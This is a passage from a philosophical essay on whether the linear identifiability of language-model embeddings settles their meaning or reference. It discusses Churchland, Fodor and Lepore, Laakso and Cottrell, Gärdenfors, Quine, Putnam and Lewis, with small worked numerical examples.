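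Kong and colleagues also consider reuse. They divide the hidden choices behind a worked solution into skills, such as substitution, and routing choices, such as which earlier result to substitute. Their theorem fixes each choice up to a renaming of its own states, which rules out any recoding that mixes two choices. One of its conditions is that the context leaves only a few options open. In adding 58 and 67, for instance, anyone who has worked out that 8 + 7 = 15 has to write 5 and carry 1.

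Someone who has separated the choices correctly should also be able to recombine them in new problems. In experiments with invented string transformations, Kong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on combined tasks enabled models to solve new combinations and made them as accurate on the single steps as direct training on those steps did. This suggests that models can separate the factors in a task, although the researchers had built the factors into these tasks.

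Each of these replies adds an assumption about the world or about how the data vary, and some are plausible. If the assumptions hold, they can rule out "gender XOR number". But the name "gender" still has to come from outside the theorem, as with the disturbance to rainfall, unless the tokens can provide it.

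## Whether a place in a representation space fixes a concept

In the latent-variable theorems, the name of a hidden variable has to come from outside. Some philosophers hope to do without such labels by holding that a region in a space of representations stands for dogs and not for cats because of its position in that space. This claim is about what distinguishes one concept from another, and it leaves aside whether networks have concepts at all.

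### State-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed the best-known version of this view, which his critics call state-space semantics. If we treat the activity of each neuron in a group as a coordinate, every pattern of activity is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. For Churchland, a pattern's content is the position of its point, and two patterns are similar in content to the degree that their points are close. One of his examples, which Fodor and Lepore (1999) discuss in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, is a space of faces. It has three dimensions for simplicity, though Churchland thinks the real one probably has at least twenty. If one dimension is nose width, a point far along it represents a face with a wide nose, and faces that look alike have points close together.

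Some trained networks arrange their inputs in this way. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) mentions NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its internal activations for the hard "c" were close to those for "k", and vowels and consonants formed two large groups.

A theory of concepts also has to explain when two people share one. Matching one person's concepts with another's in a way that preserves their meaning is a perennial problem, according to Churchland's *Neurosemantics* (2009).

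### The objection from Fodor and Lepore

In their 1992 book *Holism*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that state-space semantics can't solve this problem:

1. Two people's concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space.
2. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same.
3. The dimensions must be the same in meaning, because we can't interpret a position until we know whether its axis stands for, say, the width of a nose or the weight of the nose's owner.
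4. So we have to know when two dimensions mean the same before we can compare two people's concepts.

Churchland wanted to replace sameness of meaning with similarity. If the argument is right, he still needs sameness for the dimensions of the space, which is "the old semantic identity problem back again".

The 1999 paper adds an example. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and a friend has never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara, and your friend's does not. Churchland's geometry defines closeness only within one space, so it can't measure how similar your concept of Nebraska is to your friend's. Fodor and Lepore also ask where the dimensions get their meaning. If the nose-width axis got its meaning from its position in some further space, we could ask the same question about the axes of that space.

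They doubt that similarity would be enough even if we could measure it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true of Nixon in a coma. If a theory assigned "is dead" only a range of similar conditions, we could not use it to determine when the sentence is true. The worry applies to language models too, because independently trained models match only roughly and so can be compared only by similarity.

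### Distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell reply that the dimensions don't have to match. They propose that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own space. To compare two networks, they present the same stimuli to both and record the activity of the hidden units, the neurons between input and output. For each network, they compute the Euclidean distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli, then correlate the two lists of distances. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space doesn't change the result, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

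They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a list of light intensities at different wavelengths, which they encoded in four ways to imitate species with different senses. Three encodings represented 12 intensities as decimals, binary digits or smooth bumps of activity. The fourth gave the network only the digits of the sample's serial number, which carried some information because the samples were in order of colour. They trained five networks with three hidden units on each encoding.

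Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Correlations were above 0.8 between networks with different intensity encodings, and somewhat lower between those networks and the serial-number networks. The agreement across encodings is less impressive because the inputs were already similar. Before any training, the decimal and bump encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and each had a correlation of about 0.6 with the binary encoding.

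A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn. The rest had an average correlation of 0.934 with other networks that used the same encoding. For the intensity encoding, their hidden activity had a correlation of only 0.232 with the inputs, so the networks had not just copied the pattern of the inputs. However, they all learned from the same five colour labels, and such training pushes samples with the same label together, so some of the agreement probably comes from the labels.

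In this experiment, the correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. By their own criterion, then, two networks can learn the same five colour categories and still represent the colours quite differently. They nevertheless conclude that they have found a robust criterion of content similarity of the kind Fodor and Lepore demanded. In a longer paper in 2000, they compared the rank order of the distances instead of the distances themselves.

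### What a linear map does to the reply

Neither version survives a linear change of representation. The two Paris-and-Rome models give every token the same probability after every text, but they place the texts at different distances. In the first model, the embeddings of the French and Italian texts are 1.41 apart, and each is 1 away from the embedding of "Her favourite city is". In the second, the French and city texts are 1.41 apart, and the other two pairs are 1 apart. The most distant pair has changed, and the correlation between the two lists of distances is −0.5.

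A defender of the distance view could accept this and say that the models do differ in content. But then the meaning of an embedding would depend on something that doesn't affect how the model continues any text.

The colour experiment still shows that similar training tends to produce similar distances, and Kornblith and colleagues later found the same for larger networks. Similar distances may be good evidence that two networks have learned similar things, but it is hard to see how they could make two embeddings mean the same thing.

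Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, defend a related reply for language models. They understand a word's meaning through its nearest neighbours, which we can list for spaces with different numbers of dimensions. In one of their models, the nearest neighbours of "know" are "understand", "it" and "see". They point out that rotating the whole space preserves such similarities. (This is true of cosine and Euclidean distance. It is not true of city-block distance, which they also include and which adds up the differences between coordinates. The point (1, 0) is 1 away from the origin by this measure, but 1.41 away after a rotation by 45 degrees.)

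However, other linear maps can change a text's nearest neighbours, as they did for the French text. The model with the neighbours of "know" avoids this problem because its axes are not arbitrary. It wasn't trained to predict anything, and each of its coordinates counts how often a particular word appears near the target word in a novel by Gertrude Stein.

### Two repairs

One repair replaces distances with linear relations. We choose d texts whose embeddings span the space and locate every other text by its invariant weights relative to them, such as 1 and 1 for the city text. Two models give a text the same place if they give it the same weights, so we don't have to match their axes first. But the weights don't measure closeness. No two of the d chosen texts are closer to each other than any other two, so this version can define sameness of place but not the similarity of content that Churchland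 wanted.

The other repair still compares distances but derives the metric from the output distribution. With Fisher–Rao distances, for instance, Laakso and Cottrell's test would give the two Paris-and-Rome models a correlation of 1. But these distances measure how similar predictions are, which is not quite the same as similarity of meaning.

Neuroscientists have a third option, because a brain responds slightly differently each time to the same stimulus. They can measure distances after a transformation that makes this noise equal in all directions. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the distances then capture the information available in any linear projection of the activity. A linear change of the activity changes the noise in the same way, so these distances stay the same. A language model normally computes the same embedding for the same text, so researchers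 would have to choose another source of variation to treat as noise, such as the differences between paraphrases.

Representational similarity analysis, which compares patterns of distances, has become a popular method in neuroscience. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that it can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how the systems being compared work. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a literature with many competing measures of similarity.

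### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Fodor and Lepore object to the distance reply for a different reason. They distinguish a neural space, whose axes are neurons, from a semantic space, whose axes are properties such as hardness. In their view, Laakso and Cottrell ask how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, which is no more a question about meaning than how jets and diesels can both be engines. Someone who thinks that similar brain states have similar contents needs a further argument.

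To show that contents can differ even when positions match, they describe two people whose concepts of a rock have the same position on three dimensions: hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. The second person's space also has a dimension for animacy, and this person thinks rocks are much more animate than turtles. The two concepts hardly seem similar. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that we compare two spaces by finding a copy of one inside the other. It is less effective against comparing all the distances, because the animacy dimension would move rocks away from tables, for example, and that would show up in the comparison.

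The general complaint is harder to answer. Before Laakso and Cottrell can compare distances, they have to pair the points of one network with those of the other, and they do this by using the colour sample that produced each point. Without the samples, someone who saw only the distances could not tell whether the points represented colours or a set of tastes arranged in the same pattern. The same is true of the linear relations and of distances between predictions, if we know only the numbers. (Newman's objection, discussed in a later section, makes this point about structure in general.)

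### Conceptual spaces

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors also represents concepts geometrically, but as regions in spaces whose dimensions have a psychological meaning, such as hue or size. Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that a property is natural only if its region is convex, as Strößner reports in *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces*. If two shades are both red, every shade between them should be red too. A natural concept in this sense is easy to process and useful for thinking.

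Affine maps preserve convexity, so the convexity criterion gives the same result in every equivalent model. It can rule out some candidate concepts. Suppose texts that call for the four French pronouns have embeddings at the corners of a parallelogram, with the feminine side opposite the masculine side and the plural side opposite the singular side. "Gender XOR number" then can't divide the plane into two convex regions, because the diagonals joining its two pairs of corners cross. Gender and number can each divide the plane this way, but so can countless distinctions that have no name.

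Gärdenfors connects convexity with prototypes, the most typical instances of concepts. Assigning each item to the concept with the nearest prototype always produces convex regions if distance is Euclidean. But an affine map can change which prototype is nearest to an item.

Suppose concept A has its prototype at (0, 0) and concept B at (2, 1), and an item lies at (1.2, 0). The item is 1.2 from A's prototype and 1.28 from B's, so it belongs to A. If we halve the second coordinates, B's prototype moves to (2, 0.5), while A's prototype and the item don't move. The item's distance to B's prototype falls to 0.94, so it now belongs to B. Both ways of dividing the space have a straight boundary and convex regions, so we can't use convexity to decide which is right.

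To see what does survive, we can write the rule as a score. The squared distance from an item f to a prototype p is |f|² − 2f · p + |p|². Since |f|² is the same for every prototype, the nearest prototype is the one with the highest value of

f · p − |p|²/2.

This has the same form as a token's score in a model with output biases, with p in place of the unembedding. In the example, A always scores 0, and B scores 2a + b − 2.5 for an item at (a, b), which is −0.1 for our item. If we halve the second axis, we can keep every score the same by doubling the second weight. B then scores 2a + 2b − 2.5, where b is now the halved coordinate. But the weights (2, 2) are no longer the position of B's prototype, which is now (2, 0.5). The classification stays the same, but we can no longer describe it as finding the nearest prototype.

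Gärdenfors can reply that his metric is not arbitrary, because psychologists can estimate it from people's judgements of similarity. (*Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* notes that similarity may fall exponentially with distance rather than linearly.) If halving an axis changed which of two prototypes was closer, people's judgements would be evidence against one of the two scalings. We could also ask a language model for such judgements, but its answers would come from its output distribution, so this would be another way to derive a metric from its predictions.

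Even convexity depends on the metric if we define "between" by distances. *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces* suggests city-block distance for size and age, under which only boxes with sides parallel to the axes are convex. The map from (a, b) to (a + b, b) turns such a box into a slanted parallelogram, which is not convex in this sense.

Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, adds that the regions may not be convex even with a Euclidean metric if some concepts have more weight than others. For example, if A's prototype is at (0, 0), B's is at (3, 0), and distances from A's prototype count double, then the items at (−4, 0) and (2, 0) belong to B, but the one halfway between them, at (−1, 0), belongs to A.

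### Causes and inferences

Fodor holds that content consists entirely of lawful relations between the mind and the world, so no relation among representations fixes a concept. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, calls this view informational atomism. Roughly, a representation means *dog* because dogs reliably cause it, regardless of where it lies among other representations.

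Fodor and Lepore use this view to challenge Churchland to explain how the dimensions get their meaning. As they read him, he answers that a dimension such as redness gets its meaning from causal relations with red things. But if causal relations are enough for redness, they could also give the concept *dog* its meaning directly, and the concept's position in the space would be unnecessary. Churchland could reply that few concepts have such reliable causes, and that a concept such as justice depends on its relations to other concepts. The atomist also has to explain why it is an error when a fox at dusk makes someone think of a dog, and not evidence that the concept covers both dogs and foxes at dusk.

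For an atomist, an identifiability theorem for language models is irrelevant. Multiplying all the embeddings by a matrix doesn't change what in the world causes them, and the equivalence class contains no information about those causes.

The main alternative is that a representation's role fixes its content. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes functional-role semantics, which holds that a state's content depends on its position in a web of causal relations within the thinker. Inferential-role theories are more specific about the kind of role. As Grindrod and colleagues explain, Gilbert Harman held that inferences determine meaning, while Robert Brandom explains meaning through the commitments and entitlements that speakers take on. For example, someone who says "Rex is a dog" is committed to "Rex is an animal".

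The linear class suits an inferential-role theory of meaning better than it suits Churchland's. Equivalent models continue every text in the same way, so if an expression's role lies in how it affects the continuation, they give every expression the same role, even though lengths and angles vary within the class. But a likely continuation may not be a valid inference. A model may assign high probability to a fallacious conclusion because people often draw it, whereas Brandom's entitlements concern what a speaker has the right to say.

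If every difference in how two models continue a text counts as a difference in role, role theories also imply that two independently trained models will almost never share a concept. A role theorist could avoid this by saying that only some inferences belong to a word's meaning and that the rest reflect beliefs about the world. Fodor rejected both this distinction and role theories, as Rey (2018) recalls in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*.

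Brandom argued in 2007 that a speaker and hearer can communicate without shared content if they can keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements. Fodor and Lepore replied that this still depends on an account of similarity of meaning, which he hadn't given. Grindrod and colleagues try to provide one with their lists of neighbours. They built models from growing collections of text and found that a word's relations to other words resist change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. They made their larger model with Word2vec, which scores words by dot products, so its vectors have the same linear freedom as a next-token predictor's. They would have to repeat the comparison with a measure that linear maps don't change to show that the stability comes from what the model has learned rather than from how it stores its vectors.

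## Quine's and Putnam's arguments about reference

The philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that even if we knew everything a person was disposed to say, and which of the person's sentences were true, we could still interpret the person's words as referring to quite different things. Like the linear theorem, their arguments pair two changes that cancel out, but the changes are to what the words refer to rather than to the vectors inside a model.

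### Gavagai

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. The linguist notices that speakers say "Gavagai" when a rabbit appears, guesses that it means "Rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations. Quine defines the sentence's stimulus meaning as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to say yes, together with those that would prompt a no. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, "Rabbit" is a good translation of "Gavagai" as a one-word sentence, meaning roughly "There's a rabbit".

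The word "gavagai" might still not refer to rabbits. It could apply to rabbit stages, which are brief segments of a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit. It could also name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or the universal "rabbithood". All of these are present whenever a rabbit is, and anyone who points to one also points to the others.

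The linguist can ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one only by using other native words, which also need translating. Suppose the word *plok* seems to mean "is the same as". The linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and the speaker agrees that this gavagai *plok* that one. When the linguist points to two different rabbits, the speaker disagrees. At least three pairs of translations for *gavagai* and *plok* fit both answers.

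| "gavagai" | *plok* | Ear and foot of one rabbit | Two rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Is the same as | Yes | No |
| Undetached rabbit part | Is part of the same animal as | Yes | No |
| Rabbit stage | Is a stage of the same animal as | Yes | No |

If we changed only the translation of "gavagai" to "rabbit part", the speaker's first answer would be wrong, because an ear is not a foot. Changing the translation of *plok* as well would make it right again. We would also have to adjust how we translate number words and plurals, since one rabbit has many parts. Quine holds that we can make such adjustments throughout the language and still fit everything its speakers are disposed to say.

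### Reference and translation

Quine's claim about "gavagai", known as the inscrutability of reference, concerns what single terms refer to, while his indeterminacy of translation concerns whole sentences. "There's a rabbit" is a good translation of the sentence "Gavagai" whichever row of the table we choose, and Quine accepts that a claim about the sentence's stimulus meaning is either right or wrong.

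Most sentences, such as "Neutrinos lack mass", have no such close link to what a speaker is currently seeing or hearing. To translate them, the linguist relies on what Quine calls analytical hypotheses, guesses that match native words and constructions with English ones. Quine claims that two complete sets of these guesses could fit all the speakers' dispositions but give incompatible translations of countless sentences. One translation of a sentence could even be true and the other false, as long as no stimulation would lead anyone to assent to either. In his view, there is then no "objective matter to be right or wrong about".

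Someone could accept that reference is inscrutable but reject this further claim. The table gives a worked example of inscrutability, but Quine concedes that two rival translations of a whole language would be hard to produce, because the second would take as much work as the first. He argues for indeterminacy on the general ground that the sentences we can check directly are too few to settle how to translate the rest.

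Linguists would translate a short, common word as "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part", because people tend to have short words for things that stand out as wholes. Quine considers this a sensible working rule, not a law about how people speak.

### Proxy functions

In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine used a more general method based on proxy functions. A proxy function replaces every object we talk about with another object, and never gives two objects the same replacement. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument for inscrutability.

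Suppose every person has an identity number, and Ann's is 17 and Bob's is 42. We can reinterpret "Ann" as a name for 17, "Bob" as a name for 42, and "is older than" as a relation that holds between two numbers if the first number's owner was born before the second's. "Ann is older than Bob" is now about numbers, but it is true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one.

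In the "gavagai" case, Quine had to reinterpret "is the same as" because one rabbit has many parts. A proxy function is one-to-one, so two names refer to the same number exactly when they used to refer to the same person, and "is the same as" can keep its usual meaning.

### Permuting three objects

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam chose his proxies from the objects the language was already about. Suppose the world contains only a cat called Tibbles, a mat and a cherry, and the cat is on the mat. Let π be the permutation that sends the cat to the cherry, the mat to the cat and the cherry to the mat. Under the new interpretation, a word that originally referred or applied to an object d refers or applies to π(d) instead.

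| Expression | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" | The cat | The cherry |
| "is a cat" | The cat | The cherry |
| "is a mat" | The mat | The cat |
| "is a cherry" | The cherry | The mat |
| "is on" | The cat and the mat, in that order | The cherry and the cat, in that order |

"A cat is on a mat" is still true, because "cat" now applies to the cherry, "mat" applies to the cat, and "is on" applies only to the cherry and the cat, in that order. "Is on" no longer has to do with one thing resting on another. "A cherry is on a mat" is still false, because "cherry" now applies to the mat, and "is on" does not apply to the mat and the cat in that order.

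Every other sentence keeps its truth value too, as we can prove in three steps.

- Simple sentences: the new "is a cat" applies to π(d) exactly when the old one applied to d, so "Tibbles is a cat" keeps its truth value. The same reasoning works for pairs of objects. Identity sentences also keep their truth values, because π never sends two objects to the same place.
- Sentences with "not", "and", "or" or "if": their truth values depend only on those of their parts, which have not changed.
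- Sentences with "something" or "everything": to check whether something is a cat, we go through all three objects. Under the new interpretation we go through the same three cases in a different order, so we get the same answer.

The proof works equally well for larger worlds. Three objects have six permutations, counting the one that moves nothing, and ten have 3,628,800.

### Cats and cherries

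One might object that an interpretation has to do more than get the actual truth values right. If the cat got off the mat, "A cat is on a mat" should become false under the new interpretation too. Putnam answered this objection with an example that keeps the ordinary meaning of "on" but defines two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", which apply to different things in different circumstances.

| Circumstances | "cat\*" applies to | "mat\*" applies to | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
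|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks | False |

In the last row, "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is false because no cherry is ever on a quark. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as "A cat is on a mat". In the actual world, some cats are on mats and some cherries are on trees, so "cat\*" applies to cherries. If someone had meant "cat\*" by "cat", no one could have told from the sentence "A cat is on a mat". Putnam extended the permutation argument to all sentences in all possible circumstances.

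Putnam argued that whether "cat\*" seems contrived depends on which words we start with. Our definition of "cat\*" mentions what is happening elsewhere, but a person who grew up with "cat\*" and other suitable starred words would have to define our "cat" in an equally roundabout way.

Azzouni notes in *Putnam version* that Putnam always discusses "operational" and "theoretical" constraints on reference before he permutes anything. A theoretical constraint usually requires certain sentences to be true. An operational constraint links sentences to observations, and might require "A cat is on a mat" to be true in most cases where a person seems to see a cat on a mat. A permutation can't violate either kind, because it leaves every sentence true in the same circumstances.

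### How the arguments compare with the linear theorem

We can write Putnam's permutation as a matrix. Suppose the vector for Tibbles the cat is (1, 0, 0), the mat's is (0, 1, 0) and the cherry's is (0, 0, 1). Each predicate's vector has a 1 for every object it applies to and a 0 for the others, so "is a cat" is also (1, 0, 0). "Tibbles is a cat" is then true if the dot product of the two vectors is 1. The permutation multiplies the object vectors by a matrix P and the predicate vectors by P⁻ᵀ, which for a permutation is the same as P. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, so it stays the same. A token's score stays the same for this reason too when M multiplies the embeddings and M⁻ᵀ multiplies the pivot differences.

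| | Quine's linguist | Putnam's permutation | Linear theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | What "gavagai" applies to | What every name refers to | Every embedding |
| What compensates | The translation of "is the same as" and related words | What every predicate applies to | Every pivot difference |
| What stays fixed | Dispositions to assent and dissent | The truth value of every sentence | Every next-token probability |
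| Which changes are possible | No general description | Every permutation | Invertible linear maps |

The linear theorem allows far less freedom than Putnam's permutations do, because invertible linear maps are only a few of the ways to rearrange the points of a plane. For instance, a linear map has to keep the embedding of "Her favourite city is" equal to the sum of the French and Italian ones, but a permutation need not. Putnam's permutations correspond to matrices only because each object has its own dimension, whereas a language model fits an unlimited number of texts into a few thousand dimensions.

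Both results have a converse, though Putnam's is more limited. In the three-object world, one long sentence can state how many objects there are, which predicates apply to each and which objects are on which. Any interpretation that makes this sentence true has the same pattern as the original, so some permutation turns one into the other. The true sentences therefore identify the interpretation up to a permutation, much as the predictions identify a suitable model up to a linear map. With infinitely many objects this can fail, because two interpretations can agree on every sentence of standard first-order logic and still differ in how many objects they contain. Quine states no converse, since he does not say exactly which retranslations would fit.

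The most important difference among the three cases is what they change. None of them changes the words themselves, as exchanging words throughout a body of text would. Putnam's permutation changes what the words refer to without changing anything about the speaker. A linear map changes the vectors inside a model, and the world stays the same.

We can therefore combine the two changes freely. The two Paris-and-Rome models have different embeddings. For either model, we can interpret "Paris" in the usual way, or we can permute the cities so that "Paris" refers to Rome and change what all the other words apply to so that the same sentences stay true. All four combinations of model and interpretation have the same next-token probabilities.

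### The missing premise

So the linear theorem does not by itself show that reference is indeterminate. Even if a stronger theorem fixed every coordinate of every vector, Putnam could still permute the things the words refer to. And if something fixed the reference of every word, the embeddings would still be free to change by a matrix. To get from equal predictions to indeterminate reference, we need another premise:

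*Nothing fixes what a model's expressions refer to except its next-token probabilities.*

If only a model's probabilities can fix what its tokens refer to, the permutation argument is enough to show that their reference isn't fixed, and we don't need the theorem. The model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, and reinterpreting the tokens doesn't change those probabilities. Requiring an interpretation that makes the model's most confident sentences true wouldn't help, because a permuted interpretation would make the same sentences true. If something other than the probabilities can help fix reference, it might favour one interpretation.

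The theorem would matter more if reference depended on a property that linear maps can change. For example, if what a direction stands for depended on its angles with other directions, reference could differ between two models with the same predictions. But it could still be determinate within each model.

The premise is similar to Quine's assumption that dispositions to speak are all the evidence there is about meaning. His evidence is richer, though, because it includes how people respond to rabbits, while a text-only model responds only to words. If Quine is right that even the richer evidence doesn't determine what words refer to, next-token probabilities can't determine it either. But several philosophers think he and Putnam left something out.

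### Evans on predication

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Gareth Evans replied to Quine that a theory of what words refer to should also explain how speakers combine them. Suppose a brown rabbit has one white foot, and a speaker denies that there is a white gavagai. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts and the native word for white simply meant "white", the foot would be a white gavagai and the speaker would be wrong.

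A defender of the rabbit-part translation can answer that the native word means "part of a white animal" when it is combined with "gavagai". But this translation has to specify which parts make up one animal, so it still relies on the boundaries of whole rabbits. It seems simpler to say that the speaker is talking about rabbits. Quine could reply that preferring the simpler account is another working rule, like preferring to translate short words as terms for wholes. However, when two theories explain the same facts, scientists normally prefer the simpler one, and it isn't obvious why linguists shouldn't do the same.

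Evans's point counts against rabbit parts more than against proxy functions. If every rabbit has a proxy, "gavagai" applies to the proxies of rabbits and "white" to the proxies of white things. A white gavagai is then the proxy of a white rabbit, so a rabbit with one white foot doesn't raise the problem it raised for rabbit parts. Models learn from text that contains many such combinations of words, and this text may give us reason to prefer rabbits to rabbit parts. It can't give us this kind of reason to prefer rabbits to their proxies, because every combination works equally well for both.

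### Causes and "just more theory"

A more common reply is that cats, not cherries, generally cause people to say "cat", so the word refers to cats. Putnam answered that this causal account is just more theory, which we can reinterpret along with everything else. We can let "causes" stand for a relation that holds between cherries and uses of "cat" whenever cats cause those uses. "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" is then still true, although "cats" now refers to cherries.

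Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that this misunderstands what a constraint on reference is. The causal theorist requires that the things a word refers to really do cause its use, not just that the sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" be true under some interpretation. Cherries don't cause people to say "cat", so the permuted interpretation fails however we reinterpret the word "causes".

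Putnam could then challenge the causal theorist to show that the word "causes" in this reply refers to causation. Any answer would use more words, and he could repeat the challenge for each of them. Lewis, who credits the point to Michael Devitt, agrees that the causal theorist can't win such an exchange. But the theory may still be true, and its words may refer to causation in the way it describes. This seems right, because an account of how words refer has to use words, and if that were enough to refute it, every other account of anything would be refuted too.

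Lewis rejects the assumption that reference works as it does only because we have decided that it should, writing that "Referring isn't just something we do." He thinks this assumption makes the "just more theory" reply tempting, because if it were true, any constraint on reference would be something we say or think, and would itself need interpreting.

For a language model, the relevant causal chains run through people. Cats lead people to write about cats, and what they write shapes the model. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that the words models produce can have meaning because linguistic meaning depends on a language that already exists. Grindrod draws partly on Evans's later account of names, in which some people, called producers, keep a name attached to its bearer by dealing with the bearer, and others can then use the name without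 such dealings. A model could use a name as these others do, but it could not be a producer.

If Grindrod is right, the premise about next-token probabilities is false, because the practices of human speakers help to fix what a model's words mean. But this account covers the words a model produces. No community uses the directions in a model's embedding space to communicate, so these directions can't get their reference directly from speakers' practices.

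### Eligibility

Lewis thinks causal theories of reference often work but sometimes fail, and that when they work, we can include the causal facts in our descriptions of what we refer to. He also thinks Putnam's argument refutes the idea that descriptions alone fix reference, so he needs a constraint other than causation.

Descriptions can certainly fix the reference of a few new words. A detective might use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and words such as "murder" already refer to something. The difficulty comes when we try to explain the whole language in this way, a view that Lewis calls global descriptivism. Our words would then refer to whatever makes our total theory true. Almost any consistent theory would come out true, provided the world contained enough things. Suppose a theory claims that there is exactly one dragon and that it breathes fire. We can make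 it true by letting "dragon" and "breathes fire" apply to one particular teaspoon and nothing else. (Max Newman had made much the same point against Bertrand Russell in 1928.)

Putnam argued against metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory could be false. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that he did not accept radical indeterminacy of reference, but thought that realists were committed to it and should therefore give up their realism. Lewis rejects global descriptivism instead of realism.

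He finds his constraint in the things we refer to. Some classes are natural, in that their members really are alike, while most are arbitrary collections. The natural ones are more eligible to be what a word refers to. Eligibility comes in degrees. For example, the class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less eligible the longer it takes to define them in terms of these.

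The correct interpretation is the one that best balances using eligible referents against making our theory true. On most interpretations that make the dragon theory true, words stand for arbitrary collections, so these interpretations do badly on eligibility. The theory can therefore be false, as it should be. Lewis admits that the balance is vague, which leaves the reference of some words moderately indeterminate.

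Lewis reports that Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) calls it "anti-nominalism" because, on this view, classes are real and some are natural while others are arbitrary. Lewis points out that physicists already claim to discover which properties are fundamental. But words such as "cat" and "tense" are far from fundamental physics, and it is much harder to say which of two everyday classes is more natural.

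The constraint is also far more effective against Putnam's argument than against Quine's. Putnam's permutations usually turn the class of cats into a miscellaneous collection. Quine's alternatives to rabbits, such as rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts, are not miscellaneous, and Lewis concedes in a footnote that they seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

### Are some directions more eligible than others?

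An invertible matrix can send any non-zero vector in a model's embedding space to any other, so no direction is special in itself. This rules out the simplest counterpart of Lewis's eligibility among the directions. The architecture may make a neuron's axis special in one network, but that is a fact about the network, whereas Lewis's constraint concerns the things that words refer to.

A closer counterpart would rank the properties that a direction might stand for. Gender might be more eligible than "gender XOR number", the recoded variable from the pronoun example. We can't establish this by comparing definitions, because "gender XOR number" can be defined in terms of gender and number, and number can be defined just as briefly in terms of gender and "gender XOR number". The ranking has to depend on something outside the definitions, such as whether gender and number vary separately in the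 world.

The sparsity rule of Zheng and colleagues, which favoured gender and number, could serve as a rough test of this. Researchers can measure sparsity, which they can't do with Lewis's notion. But the result depends on which collections of text they compare, and Lewis wanted a ranking that doesn't depend on anyone's choices.

Even a perfect ranking would leave cases like Quine's unresolved. Suppose a linear probe gives high readings after French texts. It might be detecting that the text is in French, or that the next word will be in French. Both are perfectly natural properties, so eligibility can't decide between them. We can test which one the probe detects by checking its reading after "The French word for dog is", where the text is in English but the next word should be French. Separating "the text is in French" from "the writer is using French" is much harder, because the two occur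 together in almost any text we could give the model.

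## Whether a fixed vocabulary anchors the labels

The identifiability theorems compare models that share a list of tokens, many of which are ordinary words. This vocabulary might give us a way to label the vectors and hidden variables, even if they don't come with labels. For example, a direction that makes "cat" more likely seems to be related to cats.

### The case for anchoring

The linear theorem matches two models token by token. If a matrix converts one model's embeddings into the other's, the corresponding matrix must convert each token's pivot difference into the same token's pivot difference in the other model. In the first Paris-and-Rome model, for example, we may swap the two coordinates of every vector. The pivot difference of "Paris" changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2), but the French text's embedding changes too, so "Paris" keeps its score. If we instead exchange only the unembeddings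 of "Paris" and "Rome", the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.787 after "The capital of France is". It no longer belongs to the class because its predictions have changed. For the same reason, no permitted change can put "cherry" in the role of "cat" unless the model gives the two tokens equal probabilities after every text.

This lets us describe a direction in the embedding space by the tokens it promotes. Adding a vector v to an embedding changes the score of a token y, relative to the pivot, by the invariant v · g₀(y). In the French pronoun model, with "il" as the pivot, the direction (1, 0, 1) raises the scores of "elle" and "elles" by 1 relative to "il" and leaves that of "ils" unchanged. Every equivalent model has a direction with the same effects, and only one such direction if the diversity condition holds.

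The hidden values in Liu and colleagues' latent-variable theorem are also linked to the tokens by the probabilities p(c | y). In the pronoun example, only one joint value of gender and number can produce "elle", so we can call it "the value behind 'elle'" however we number the values. This anchor is weaker with real text, because nobody can calculate p(c | y) from a corpus that doesn't record c.

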